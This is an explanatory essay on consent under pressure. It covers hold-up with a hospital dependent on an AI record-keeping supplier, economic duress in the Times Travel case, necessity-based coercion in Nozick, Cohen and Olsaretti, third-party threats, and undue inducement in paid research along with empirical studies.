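Hold-up can hurt the stronger party too. Suppose the managers expect to need the service for ten years and foresee that the price will rise to 200 after the third, and that a rebuilt department would cost 300 in its first year and 100 a year from then on. If they adopted the system, their cheapest option would be to rebuild in the fourth year, for a total of 1,020 over the ten years. Keeping the records by hand throughout would cost 1,000, so they would do slightly better to refuse the system. Yet it saves 80 a year compared with doing the work by hand, so the two sides could have shared 800 over the decade. The provider loses its share of that gain because the managers cannot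 trust it not to raise the price.

The provider would therefore benefit from committing to a price in advance. A ten-year contract at any fixed price between 20 and 100 would leave both sides better off than no deal. Klein and colleagues discuss enforceable long-term contracts of this kind, as well as joint ownership of assets. Another remedy is vertical integration, in which one firm takes over the other's part of the business. The hospital, for instance, might buy the system outright and run it itself. Klein and colleagues assume that as assets become more specialised, the cost of using contracts rises faster than the cost of integrating, so firms with the most to lose will tend to merge.

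These remedies work best before the hospital gives up its alternatives, while it can still reject a provider that won't commit to such terms. Experienced managers therefore have a weaker complaint about the renewal if they could have had a longer contract and didn't ask for one. This objection has less force against customers who could not have foreseen the problem or could not have got such terms from any supplier.

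### A sole supplier in court

The UK Supreme Court considered a business in this position in *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021). Times Travel, a Birmingham travel agent, sold almost nothing but the airline's tickets to Pakistan, and at the time no other airline flew there directly from Britain. The airline could end the contract at a month's notice, and its own lawyer agreed that the agent had taken the risk of relying on one supplier without legal safeguards.

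Several agents believed that the airline owed them commission, and some sued. In September 2012 the airline gave Times Travel notice that it was ending their contract and cut its fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60. The contract allowed both steps, but the cut would soon have put Times Travel out of business. The airline offered a new agreement and refused to let one of Times Travel's directors take a draft away to get legal advice. A week after the cut, Times Travel signed the agreement, which restored its tickets but gave up any claim to the old commission.

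Times Travel later asked the courts to cancel the agreement, arguing that it had signed under duress. It claimed more than £1.2 million in commission. The trial judge found that the airline had owed commission but had genuinely believed it did not owe most of it. He cancelled the agreement, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and all five Supreme Court judges sided with the airline.

The judges agreed that a threat to do something lawful can amount to duress. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, a victim of economic duress must show that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused the agreement, and that there was no reasonable alternative. Nobody disputed that Times Travel met the last two conditions, so the case was about whether the pressure was illegitimate.

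Lord Hodge, writing for four of the judges, found that English courts had recognised lawful-act duress in only two kinds of case. In one, someone uses his knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit from the criminal or the criminal's family. In the other, someone who faces a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position, so that she has to drop the claim.

Lord Hodge gave the example of shipowners who broke a contract by hiring their ship to someone else. They promised the customer a replacement and full compensation, so the customer did not look for another ship. When it was too late to find one, they refused to provide the replacement unless the customer gave up its claim to compensation. The airline, by contrast, had only made hard-nosed use of its monopoly. English law has no general doctrine against unequal bargaining power, and he thought regulating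 such inequality was a matter for Parliament.

Lord Burrows reached the same result by a different test. In his view, pressure to give up a claim is illegitimate if the stronger party deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability and made the demand in bad faith, without genuinely believing that it had a defence. The airline had increased the agent's vulnerability by cutting its tickets, but the agent had not proved bad faith. If the airline had known that it owed the money, Lord Burrows would have cancelled the agreement. Lord Hodge would have upheld it even then, unless the airline had also used reprehensible means to apply the pressure.

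Neither test would help the hospital. The provider is asking for a price, and the hospital has no earlier claim to give up. Lord Burrows wrote that a firm may refuse to supply goods unless the customer pays, even if it doesn't believe it was already owed the money, because forbidding this would put ordinary negotiation at risk.

Zimmerman's account might favour Times Travel, because the agent would have strongly preferred to keep its 300 tickets and the airline took them away. But one could also describe the airline as declining to keep supplying them, which raises the old problem of what counts as "preventing". The UK Supreme Court mainly wanted to keep commercial contracts certain, and Lord Hodge accepted that the law leaves much objectionable conduct unchecked. The ruling means that an English firm in the agent's position is bound by what it signs, but it doesn't establish that the airline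 treated the agent fairly.

### Adding up the hospital's years

If we compare the hospital with one that never adopted the system, we still have to decide which years to count, because the first hospital's early savings keep it ahead until late in the fifth year.

The table shows the hospital's total spending since the first contract began, using the same assumption as before about the cost of rebuilding.

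| End of year | By hand throughout | Pays 200 from year 4 | Rebuilds in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| 4 | 400 | 320 | 420 |
| 5 | 500 | 520 | 520 |
| 6 | 600 | 720 | 620 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,520 | 1,020 |

A hospital that rebuilds at once ends up only 20 behind one that never dealt with the provider, while one that keeps paying falls further behind every year. But managers who look only one year ahead will always prefer paying 200 to paying 300, so they could go on renewing indefinitely.

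The provider's position is therefore weaker the further ahead the hospital can plan. If the price stays the same for *n* years, rebuilding is cheaper whenever that price is above 100 + 200/*n*. This limit is 300 for one year, 200 for two years and 120 for ten. A hospital that can borrow the cost of rebuilding is much less dependent than one that has to balance its budget every year.

Should the early savings count when we ask whether the renewal coerces the hospital? Zimmerman touches on a similar question in a footnote about Marx, who thought capitalism was a necessary stage on the way to socialism. He asks whether workers are coerced if they suffer now so that later generations can live much better, and answers that perhaps they are only if they don't care about those generations. So he tentatively lets benefits at another time affect whether someone is coerced.

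For past benefits this seems wrong in most cases. If the factory owner had employed the man on good wages for three years before kidnapping him, the kidnapping would be no less coercive. Otherwise people could earn the right to coerce someone by first treating her well. The early savings should count only if they were part of the same bargain as the later price, as when a borrower knowingly accepts a low interest rate for three years and a high one afterwards. The hospital's first contract did not mention the renewal price, so its managers can admit that the system has saved money so far and still object to paying 200 now.

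## Consent given out of economic necessity

Many people accept bad terms because they need the money, although nobody has kidnapped them, cheated them or bought up the alternatives. Zimmerman's conditions for coercion may not cover them, but it can still seem doubtful that someone agrees freely when she would otherwise go hungry.

### A worker with one option left

Nozick defended the free market and a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined 26 men and 26 women who all want to marry and who agree on how attractive everyone is. The most attractive man and woman marry, then the next two, and so on until one man and one woman remain. Both would have preferred someone else, but they can only marry each other or stay single. Nozick thought they still marry voluntarily, because the others had a right to marry each other.

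Nozick reasoned in the same way about work. Suppose the choices of owners and other workers, A to Y, leave the last worker, Z, to choose between one job and starvation. In the passage that Zimmerman quotes, Nozick holds that Z still chooses to work voluntarily if the others "each acted voluntarily and within their rights". The political theorist C. B. Macpherson disagreed. He thought that most workers under capitalism are coerced, because they lack the capital to work for themselves and so have no choice about whether to sell their labour.

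The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that people can force someone to do something by acts they have a right to perform. Nozick's test implies that nobody forces a justly imprisoned burglar to be in prison. Cohen also compared two farmers. One fences off a path that a villager has a right to use, and the other fences off a path that he had merely allowed a villager to use. Both villagers now have to take a longer route, though only the first farmer has wronged anyone. The examples seem to refute Nozick's test, at least as an account of being forced.

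In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, Cohen pointed out that the law entitles everyone to work for no one, but that only some people can live that way. The others must work for "some or other person or group". A worker's ability to turn down a particular employer therefore doesn't refute his claim.

Cohen also considered workers who escape by opening a shop. He compared them to ten people in a locked room with one key and a door that will let only one person out. Any of them can take the key if the others don't, so each is free to leave, but they can't all leave. Cohen concluded that workers can be free individually and unfree as a group.

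### Acceptable alternatives

Olsaretti (2004) argued in *The free market, force and choice* that libertarians are wrong to treat every free choice as voluntary. Hirose, in *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, reports that on her account a choice is non-voluntary if and only if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Acceptability is objective, so a man who chooses champagne because he thinks no other drink is acceptable still chooses it voluntarily. Olsaretti's clearest example of an unacceptable alternative is going without food, water or shelter.

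*The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008) retells two cases that Serena Olsaretti uses to separate freedom from voluntariness. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. She is free to leave, since nobody would stop her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would die on the way. Wendy lives in a city surrounded by a fence she can't cross. She is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she likes it there.

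The word "because" in Olsaretti's definition makes voluntariness depend on a person's reason for choosing. Bornschein (2022) explains in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?* that a person who knows she would starve without her job still does it voluntarily if she would have chosen it over acceptable alternatives.

Olsaretti also distinguishes having to enter the market from choosing within it. If a nurse has three decent job offers and picks the one with the best hours, she chooses that job voluntarily, since the other two were acceptable. But she may have had to take some job, because she can't live without a wage. *The Physical Basis of Voluntary Trade* (Widerquist 2008) similarly argues that voluntary interaction requires a reasonable alternative to taking part in other people's projects. More competition among employers gives the nurse better jobs to choose from, but she still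 can't choose not to work. Likewise, if three firms sold record-keeping AI systems, the hospital could choose freely among them and still need one.

Critics have mostly attacked the idea of an acceptable alternative. The libertarian economist de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objected that options lie on a scale from very sweet to very bitter, with no point at which they become unacceptable. People in a rich country might barely tolerate an income when a tiny fraction of it would be enough in a poor one. Yet Olsaretti needs to classify options as either acceptable or unacceptable, because she wants to say whether the market is just. Zwolinski could accept the scale, since he thinks coercion matters to different degrees, but anyone who asks whether consent is valid has to set a cutoff.

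That alone is not a strong objection, since competence is also a matter of degree and we still distinguish adults who can consent from toddlers who can't. But the line can fall in awkward places. If the hospital can find 300 by postponing a new car park, it has an acceptable alternative to paying the provider 200. If it would have to close its emergency department to find the money, it arguably has no acceptable alternative. A rich hospital would then agree voluntarily to the same offer that a poor one accepts non-voluntarily.

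Colburn accepts most of the account but develops it in two ways. One concerns false beliefs. A robber points an empty gun at a bank manager, who opens the safe because she thinks the gun is loaded. She could safely have refused, but she acts non-voluntarily because she believes she has no acceptable alternative. Another manager, who wrongly believes the gun is empty, opens the safe because she dislikes her employers, and so acts voluntarily. People therefore need to know about their options as well as have them.

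Colburn also wants to exclude moral reasons. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a shallow pond may jump in because any other course would be morally unacceptable, but it would be odd to call his choice non-voluntary for that reason. Colburn proposes that only serious harm to the person choosing, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own, should count. In her reply, Olsaretti (2008) accepts the point about beliefs but thinks the moral character of the options could also affect whether a choice is voluntary.

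### From necessity to invalid consent

Olsaretti's account is about when people should bear the costs of their choices. Someone who wants to use it to cancel desperate exchanges needs a longer argument:

1. If a person accepts a deal because she has no acceptable alternative, she does not accept it voluntarily.
2. If she does not accept it voluntarily, her consent is not valid.
3. If her consent is not valid, the deal has no moral force. It gives the other party no new rights, and she owes him nothing under it.

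If consent is invalid whenever someone agrees because her only alternative is unacceptable, a starving worker would not be bound by any contract she signed in order to eat. But the same would be true of a patient with gangrene who agrees to an amputation because she will otherwise die. The surgeon would have no more right to operate than if the patient had not consented.

Hardly anyone believes that a patient who will die unless her leg is amputated can't consent to the operation. Her decision still matters, because the surgeon must not operate if she would rather die than lose her leg. Some critics say that criminals who are offered a shorter sentence for taking drugs meant to stop them reoffending can't consent, because their options are so poor. In *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, Pugh answers that an account of coercion is inadequate if it also prevents severely ill patients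 from consenting to the treatment that would save them.

The argument's most likely fault is that "voluntary" changes meaning between the first premise and the second. Olsaretti herself recognises another sense, in which an act is voluntary if the person intends it and it results from their own deliberation. The patient's choice is voluntary in that sense, and that may be enough to give the surgeon permission to operate. If so, a starving worker who thinks carefully before signing can also consent.

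The patient may also agree to two separate things: that the surgeon may operate and that she will pay him. Suppose he is the only surgeon available and demands half of everything she will ever earn. He does not assault her by operating, but it is much less clear that she owes him the money, since he chose the price even though her illness made the operation necessary. The hospital's agreement can be divided in the same way. It surely permits the provider to handle the records, even if one doubts that it creates a debt of 200.

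The third premise is also too strong, because an act that lacks valid consent may still be permissible for some other reason. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that passport applicants can't be taken to have freely consented to giving their fingerprints, because they need a passport. The court still allowed the fingerprinting because it thought preventing fraud and illegal entry justified it.

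### Whether it matters who removed the options

A robber takes away his victim's alternatives, whereas a patient may lose hers to disease. Perhaps a lack of options invalidates consent only when another person caused it. *Consent and the formation of preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), which discusses consent based on preferences formed under outside influence, suggests that pressure invalidates consent only if it is strong, comes from a social source and arises from injustice. It leaves open why all three should be necessary.

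If this is right, the validity of a starving worker's consent might depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government ruined her farm, even though her employer may have had nothing to do with either. Philosophers have examined this problem using cases where one person makes a threat and another receives the consent.

Some writers think a third party's threat is like a natural misfortune. *Consent Under Pressure* (Millum, 2013) quotes Mallary and colleagues, who compared a husband's coercion of a patient to appendicitis. In their view, the doctor is responsible for neither, so the patient must decide in light of both.

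Millum disagrees. Suppose a man threatens to beat up a woman unless she gives $500 to a third person, who doesn't know about the threat and saves the money. Once she is safe, she asks for it back. The third person should return it, even though he has done nothing wrong. Millum infers from this that her consent to the transfer was never valid. The man who threatened her had in effect made a decision that only she had the right to make.

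For Millum, a threat invalidates consent only if it is illegitimate and strong enough to control the decision. A woman can legitimately tell her idle boyfriend that she will leave him unless he pays rent. He might mind her leaving more than a broken nose, but the rent he then pays is rightfully hers.

It is sometimes permissible to act on a person's consent even when it is invalid. In another of Millum's cases, someone will beat a woman unless a tattooist tattoos her. The tattooist can't prevent the beating, and she would rather have the tattoo, so he may go ahead. In a third, someone will beat a woman unless she sells her bicycle for $100. She would prefer the buyer to give her the money and let her keep the bicycle, but he needs one to get to work and can't afford to give $100 away. Millum thinks the buyer may go ahead. His test is whether the two would reach a "reasonable joint decision"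 if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. By the same test, a buyer who could easily spare the $100 should probably not take the bicycle.

Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, doubts that duress undermines consent by making it involuntary. He describes a struggling nightclub whose owner will lose $1,000 unless he lets a customer into the VIP area. In one version the customer says that he will otherwise stop coming, and in the other that he will spread false rumours. The owner is under the same pressure in both versions, but his consent is valid only in the first.

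According to Dougherty, this is because the owner can fairly complain about the rumours. He thinks consent is normally invalid if a person gives it only because someone has attached a penalty to refusing, and if she can legitimately complain about how that penalty changes her incentives. He does not require the penalty to be severe, whereas Millum thinks people should resist weak threats.

Dougherty makes an exception for someone who sincerely authorises an act in circumstances that the person being authorised can't control. If a bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot, she can validly authorise the bystander to smash the teapot. The bully could never rely on this exception, because he could withdraw the threat.

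Others have proposed views in between. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that the consent is valid if the person receiving it has offered every option he had a duty to offer, and no option he had a duty to withhold because it reduces the consenting person's autonomy. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, argue that the consent is partly valid.

Poverty is harder to classify than a threat, because often nobody has made hunger the penalty for a worker's refusal. Dougherty leaves such cases open, but suggests asking which parts of her social environment the worker has to accept when she consents and which she can still complain about. If injustice made her poor, her complaint may be against a government or a landlord rather than her employer. The employer is then in much the same position as the tattooist or the buyer of the bicycle. The cause of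 her poverty affects who owes her a remedy, but whether the employer may rely on her agreement seems to depend more on the terms he could reasonably have offered.

### The only spring in the desert

The philosopher Gordon Barnes argued that depending on someone's will need not be unjust, using the example of a traveller lost in a desert. She meets a man who knows the way and lets her follow him. She has no alternative, but he does her no wrong. Olsaretti answered, in a passage that Bornschein quotes, that it would be different if the guide demanded ten years' work at subsistence wages, because he would then be intentionally and avoidably contributing to her being forced. Bornschein replies that she is forced by being lost, which the guide did not cause. Bornschein seems right about that, but the guide does choose the terms, so the complaint against him is better understood as a complaint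 about what he demands.

The economist Friedrich Hayek strongly defended free markets, yet in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) he described what he considered a clear case of a monopolist coercing people by refusing to sell. Settlers come to an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. Another spring then dries up, and they must do whatever the owner of the remaining one demands. A famous painter who charges a huge fee for a portrait does not coerce anyone, because people can live without one. Hayek's test is whether the service is crucial to someone's existence or to what she most values.

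Hayek denied, however, that a worker facing starvation is coerced by the only man willing to employ her. He thought her plight was like a fire or a flood, so long as nobody had caused it in order to make her serve their ends. This reasoning seems to excuse the owner of the spring too, since he did not dry up the other one. Perhaps the difference is that the settlers moved there expecting a fair price, but many workers have moved to a mill town with similar expectations. Hayek accepted that a manager in a mining town could tyrannise a worker, and that employers could coerce people when unemployment was severe, but he believed such cases were exceptional in a prosperous, competitive society.

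The hospital resembles the settlers because it gave up its own supply and now has to buy from one seller. Hayek's preferred remedy for monopoly was to make the seller charge all customers the same price. This would stop the provider from charging the most dependent hospitals more, but would not help if every hospital had to pay 200.

### Blocking the exchange

The political philosopher Michael Walzer suggested a way to restrict desperate deals without deciding whether the consent is valid. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he listed "blocked exchanges", things a society does not let people buy and sell, such as human beings, political power and court verdicts. He included desperate exchanges, which he said societies block through measures such as the eight-hour day, minimum wages and safety rules. These rules stop workers from bidding against one another below a certain level. Walzer admitted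 that people will always dispute what counts as desperate.

The usual reply is that blocking or cancelling such a deal takes away the poor person's best option. If a woman prefers a dangerous job to hunger, banning the job leaves her hungry. This resembles the non-worseness claim that a deal that benefits both sides can't be morally worse than a permissible refusal to deal. The economist Michael Munger, writing for the Independent Institute, agrees that circumstances can be coercive when bargaining power is very unequal. He calls an exchange without such coercion "euvoluntary", or truly voluntary, but has argued that exchange is just even when it is not euvoluntary.

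Bornschein objects to making all non-voluntary contracts unenforceable. The rule would cover contracts between two extremely poor people, so they could hardly borrow from or trade with each other. It would also have a strange effect on union contracts. A worker whose boss can fire her at any time can usually also quit at any time, so she has few obligations the rule could cancel. But if her union wins a contract with better pay and compulsory dues, the rule would cancel her duty to pay the dues, because she had no acceptable alternative to the job.

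The hospital's managers would not want the renewal cancelled either, because they would then have to spend 300 instead of 200. They want the same service at a lower price.

One answer is that choosing a deal doesn't prove it makes someone better off. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2015) notes that if "better off" means only "what a person chose", someone who provides sexual services to avoid a beating also counts as better off. So we need an independent standard of well-being, but a hungry worker is better off with a wage by almost any such standard.

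A stronger answer is that limiting the terms need not end the deal. If the law capped the provider's price at 60 a year, the provider would still earn 40 above its costs and have good reason to continue. The hospital would then save 240 compared with its fallback, rather than 100. But a cap below the provider's costs of 20 would make it stop. Similarly, a minimum wage helps a worker whose employer can afford it and hurts one whose job disappears, so the best-option reply is correct only in some cases.

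The law can also let the weaker party decide whether to keep the deal. Times Travel, for example, asked the courts to cancel its agreement with the airline. This option protects people who would rather keep a bad bargain, but lenders and employers who expect cancellations may refuse to deal with the poor.

Olsaretti would rather give people acceptable alternatives, for instance through a guaranteed minimum income. In *Freedom as the Power to Say No*, Widerquist likewise proposes a basic income, arguing that people who can meet their needs only by working for others are effectively forced labourers. Such a policy leaves every existing job offer in place. Bornschein objects that taxpayers would fund it under threat of legal penalties, so their payments would not be voluntary either. This objection is serious for libertarians who think nearly every enforceable duty needs consent, but much less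 so for people who already accept taxes for roads and courts.

A basic income would let a worker refuse any employer. Money alone would help a hospital that depends on an AI supplier less, because the hospital would still need time to hire and train new staff. It could more easily refuse the supplier's terms if it had kept some of its old staff or could switch quickly to another supplier.

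## Offers that seem too good to refuse

People with no decent alternative may accept a bad offer because refusing would be worse. People may also accept an offer because it is so good, and this has long worried research ethicists. If a drug company offered healthy volunteers $5,000 to spend two weeks testing a new medicine, many ethics committees would hesitate to approve the payment, though hardly anyone would object to an employer who paid the same amount for two weeks' work.

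The usual name for this worry is undue inducement, or undue influence. *The Belmont Report*, the 1979 statement of principles behind American research rules, distinguishes it from coercion, which involves an overt threat of harm. Undue influence works through "an offer of an excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward". Consent is valid only if it is free of both. The definition doesn't explain how to tell when a reward is excessive, and Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, complain that many oversight bodies therefore prefer to keep payments minimal. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* (Al, Brehaut and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 610 American research ethics professionals, in which 97% thought it acceptable to reimburse healthy volunteers but only 58% thought it acceptable to use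 money to motivate them.

### Four complaints under one name

People who call a payment undue may mean any of four things, and only two of them count against the volunteer's consent.

They may mean that the money distorts her judgement of the risk. With $5,000 in mind, she skims the page on side effects or persuades herself that they only happen to other people. She may then fail the information condition for valid consent, though she might still meet it on Bromwich and Millum's undemanding view.

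They may instead mean that the money overrides her settled values. Al and colleagues describe someone who distrusts the researchers and doesn't want to take part, but finds the payment too hard to turn down. They think her decision may be involuntary even if she understands the risks perfectly. Their test, taken from the philosopher John Christman, is whether she would feel alienated from the decision if she reflected on how she came to make it. Frankfurt similarly thought that an offer coerces someone if it works through a desire that he can't resist but would overcome if he could. A gambler who is trying to quit might fit this description if somebody offers to pay him in casino chips. A father who dislikes clinical trials but joins one to pay for his daughter's schooling probably doesn't, because he stands by his reason for joining. This complaint does bear on whether consent is valid,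 but it may apply to few volunteers.

A third complaint is that large payments attract mainly poor people, who bear the risks of research that also benefits the rich. That may well be unjust, but it doesn't make the poor volunteers' consent invalid.

People can consent to offers that are hard to resist, such as a job at twice their present salary or a cure for a painful disease. Some people object to an offer simply because it is hard to resist, but that alone does not rule out consent.

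Payment may also tempt volunteers to hide an illness that would exclude them, which can endanger them and spoil the results. Al and colleagues report good evidence that payment leads some people to lie, but also a study suggesting that larger payments don't make this worse. They recommend checking what volunteers say, for instance against a registry of trial participants.

### Emanuel's argument from reasonable risk

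The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued in *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004) that no payment for joining an otherwise ethical trial is an undue inducement. In his view, an inducement is undue only if it clouds someone's judgement and so leads her to take a serious risk against her interests, and an ethics committee should never approve a trial with such a risk, even for unpaid volunteers.

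Emanuel and colleagues later made a similar argument about research in poor countries. Stuart Rennie, in Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, pointed out that their argument seems to allow researchers to offer "whopping big sums of cash" for any low-risk study. Emanuel could accept this, since overpaying people to do something safe is not obviously terrible.

A more serious difficulty is that a committee judges whether a risk is reasonable for volunteers in general. A small chance of lasting numbness in the fingers might be reasonable for most people but not for a concert pianist. If the payment stops her from considering what numbness would mean for her, the committee's approval doesn't protect her.

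Emanuel's argument is also about harm, but consent does more than prevent harm. Suppose a volunteer is so dazzled by the payment that he doesn't realize he is agreeing to a blood test. The test will not hurt him much, but nobody has his permission to put a needle in his arm. Al and colleagues make the same point about voluntariness. Someone who takes part in a trial against her will is wronged, however safe the trial is.

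Emanuel answers such worries by comparing research with work. People do things for money every day that they would not do otherwise, and daily life would be very different if this were unethical. Al and colleagues reply that a trial participant lets others test things on her body, and that public trust in medicine depends on a higher standard of voluntariness than we expect in an office. This seems a good reason to check carefully that volunteers agree freely, but it doesn't show that money makes them less free.

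Al and colleagues suggest limiting incentives to 100 euros, on top of expenses and compensation for the volunteer's time, until there is better evidence. They propose looking for higher rates of regret and dropout among people who received larger incentives. They admit that these signs are imperfect, because people also regret decisions that were entirely their own.

### Feinberg's millionaire

Some offers are irresistible even to people whose judgement is clear. Feinberg imagined a woman whose child will die without expensive surgery. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time. According to *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer*, Feinberg compared the millionaire with a gunman who threatens to shoot the child unless she sleeps with him. He thought the woman would find the two men's terms equally irresistible and equally repugnant.

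The woman understands exactly what the millionaire wants and what she will get. By her own values, she may also be right to accept, since she cares more about her child's life than about avoiding the millionaire. If her consent is invalid, the reason must be something other than a mistake or a passing temptation.

Feinberg thought that the millionaire coerces her, because he uses her desperate situation to force her to do what he wants, but that her consent is still valid. He thought a coercive offer nearly always invalidates consent if the person making it deliberately created the other's vulnerability, but often doesn't if he merely found her in that state. Wertheimer and his co-author Franklin Miller disagree with Feinberg partly about what "coerces" means. They agree that her consent is valid but deny that the millionaire coerces her, since he doesn't propose to violate any of her rights.

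The comparison with the gunman is awkward for anyone who thinks an irresistible offer always invalidates consent. As with Dougherty's nightclub owner, the pressure is the same in both cases, so treating them differently requires some other difference, such as the gunman's threat to violate her son's rights. Feinberg relies on who created her vulnerability, but he never fully explains why this should matter to consent if it doesn't matter to coercion.

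Even if the woman's consent is valid, the millionaire may wrong her by making the offer. The philosopher Lene Bomann-Larsen, writing about offers of medical treatment to criminals, argues that making someone an offer can fail to respect them as a moral equal even if they accept it voluntarily.

### Paying patients to join real trials

Whether money distorts judgement is partly an empirical question. Halpern, Volpp and colleagues tested it in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation* (2021) by randomly varying how much money they offered patients to join two real trials. One compared ways to help people stop smoking, and the other aimed to get hospital patients to walk more. The table shows how many patients consented.

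| | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking trial (654 patients) | 21.8% | 35.9% for $200 | 47.1% for $500 |
| Walking trial (642 patients) | 45.4% | 48.1% for $100 | 43.0% for $300 |

Money more than doubled consent in the smoking trial and made no clear difference in the walking trial.

Halpern and colleagues tested for undue inducement by asking patients how risky they thought the trial was. People who think a trial is risky should be less likely to join it. If money makes them disregard the risk, it should deter them less when they are offered more. The researchers found no sign of this in either trial, and they did not find that money had a greater effect on people with lower incomes. Larger payments did not significantly change how long patients spent reading about the risks, how well they understood the trial, or whether they felt coerced.

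Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021), in *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, objected that the main test measures how much perceived risk affects the decision, whereas many ethicists worry that money changes how people perceive that risk. The secondary results partly address this objection, since patients who were offered more money did not see the trials as less risky.

The other objection is about the threshold. No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, so the researchers had to decide how large an effect would count as undue, and they chose an odds ratio of 2. Suppose 40% of paid patients join however risky they think the trial is. The payment would then count as undue if high perceived risk cut enrolment among unpaid patients from 40% to 25%, but not if it cut enrolment to 26%. Ngo and colleagues are right that choosing the threshold is an ethical judgement.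 However, a much stricter threshold would have led to the same conclusion here, because the upper confidence limits for the effect were only 1.15 and 0.99.

A more important limit is that neither trial was very dangerous. A few hundred dollars did not make patients careless about joining a trial that involved going for walks or quitting smoking, but the results don't show how $5,000 would affect someone considering an untested drug.

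Later evidence has mostly been about who joins. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same two trials in *Financial incentives to address representativeness in randomized clinical trials* and found that payment was associated with smaller gaps in enrolment between Black and white patients. Whether this is good news depends on whether one sees joining a trial as a burden or an opportunity. In *Research exploring monetary incentives for recruiting and retaining participants*, Mongelli, Adamson and colleagues (2026) found 145 studies of payment in trials that might benefit the participants. Only seven of these were randomised tests of payment for recruitment inside a trial, and only 13 took place in low- or middle-income countries, where the worry about undue inducement is often greatest.

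### Paying students to eat insects

In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making* (2024), the economist Sandro Ambuehl divided the hypothesis of undue inducement into two claims and tested both. The first is that higher pay makes people look for information in a biased way. The second is that this harms them, so that some transactions are acceptable at low pay but not at high pay.

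He offered 671 American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects such as mealworms and mole crickets. Most could first choose between a video about why they might want to eat insects and one about why they might not. The higher payment raised the share who chose the encouraging video from 81.2% to 88.7%. It also raised acceptance of the offer from 38% to 71% among students who could choose a video, and from 36% to 59% among those who couldn't. The larger increase among students who could choose suggests that their biased choice of information affected their decisions, though the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

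After deciding, the students had to look at, touch and smell the insects, and then state the least they would accept for eating them. A student who had agreed to eat them for $30 but now wanted at least $45 had made a mistake that cost her $15. Mistakes of this kind made up about a fifth of decisions at $3 and just under a tenth at $30.

One could still object that losses matter more than gains. Let *G* be the average gain from allowing a payment, *L* the average loss and *α* the weight on losses, with 1 − *α* the weight on gains. Allowing the payment does more good than harm if

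(1 − *α*)*G* > *αL*, or equivalently *α* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

The limit on *α* was 0.183 for the $3 offer and 0.915 for the $30 offer. No weight *α* would allow the $3 offer and forbid the $30 offer, because it would have to be both below 0.183 and above 0.915. If gains and losses count equally (*α* = 0.5), the $3 offer should be forbidden rather than the $30 offer.

Ambuehl argues that even a perfectly rational person would look for encouragement when the pay is high. If she stands to earn $30 rather than $3, she loses more by wrongly refusing and less by wrongly accepting. She therefore has good reason to consult sources that will stop her from wrongly refusing.

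A second experiment did find some distortion. German students could earn between €20 and €80 by taking a 50% risk of losing €100, and could first consult either a bold or a cautious computerised adviser. When the payment rose from €30 or less to €70 or more, the share who chose the bold adviser rose from 29.7% to 47.4%. Higher pay also made the students too optimistic, raising their average estimate of the chance of avoiding the loss from 48.9% to 56.6%, when the true chance was 50%. But the share of bad decisions rose only slightly, from just under 20%, and again, however heavily losses were weighted, the results did not justify allowing the lowest payment while forbidding the highest.

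These experiments are strong evidence against the assumption that biased information always does harm, but they involved students and fairly small stakes. They also measure only whether people got a good deal by their own later valuation. A vegetarian who ate a cricket for $30 and felt she had betrayed her principles would count as having got a good deal if her stated price was $25. Ambuehl says future research should study autonomy and consent as well as welfare.

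In *Who Opts In* (2022), Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart found that higher pay disproportionately attracts people who find it hard to learn about what they are agreeing to, and makes participants more likely to be disappointed. This is a reason to explain well-paid trials more carefully, and perhaps to test whether volunteers have understood them.

### Attraction and need

Suppose the drug company offers its $5,000 to a dentist with savings and to a tenant whose landlord will evict her unless she finds $1,000 by Friday. Both accept. If an ethics committee cut the payment to $1,000, the dentist would decline, but the tenant would still join, for $4,000 less. The cap would protect people from temptation, but it wouldn't make the tenant's choice any freer. A cap of $100 might keep her out of the trial, but then she would lose her home.

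*Ethical considerations around volunteer payments in a malaria human infection study* describes the practice of running studies in poor places, where people have few other sources of cash and even low payments are highly attractive. A rule against excessive payments does not stop this practice, and may give researchers an excuse for it.

Feinberg drew a similar line between coercive offers and mere enticements. An offer is coercive only if at least one of the options is a very great evil, not just a lesser good. The dentist is choosing between a comfortable life and the same life with $5,000 more, so the company entices her. The tenant's offer could be coercive because her alternative to the trial is eviction.

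High pay might still affect the tenant's judgement. The extra $4,000 could lead her to overlook a risk she would have noticed if she were thinking only about the rent. But it also compensates her better for the risks she takes, and may save her from volunteering again next month. A clearer explanation or a few days to think would address the worry about her judgement without cutting her pay.

A low price attracted the hospital to the first contract. At the renewal, it needs the service and pays because refusing would cost even more. If the prospect of saving money made the managers careless about losing their staff, their judgement failed at the first contract, when they could still have refused easily. Before they dismissed the records staff, they needed someone to ask what the service would cost in the fourth year. That would have been a more sensible protection than a higher starting price.

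## Deals that benefit both sides and are still unfair

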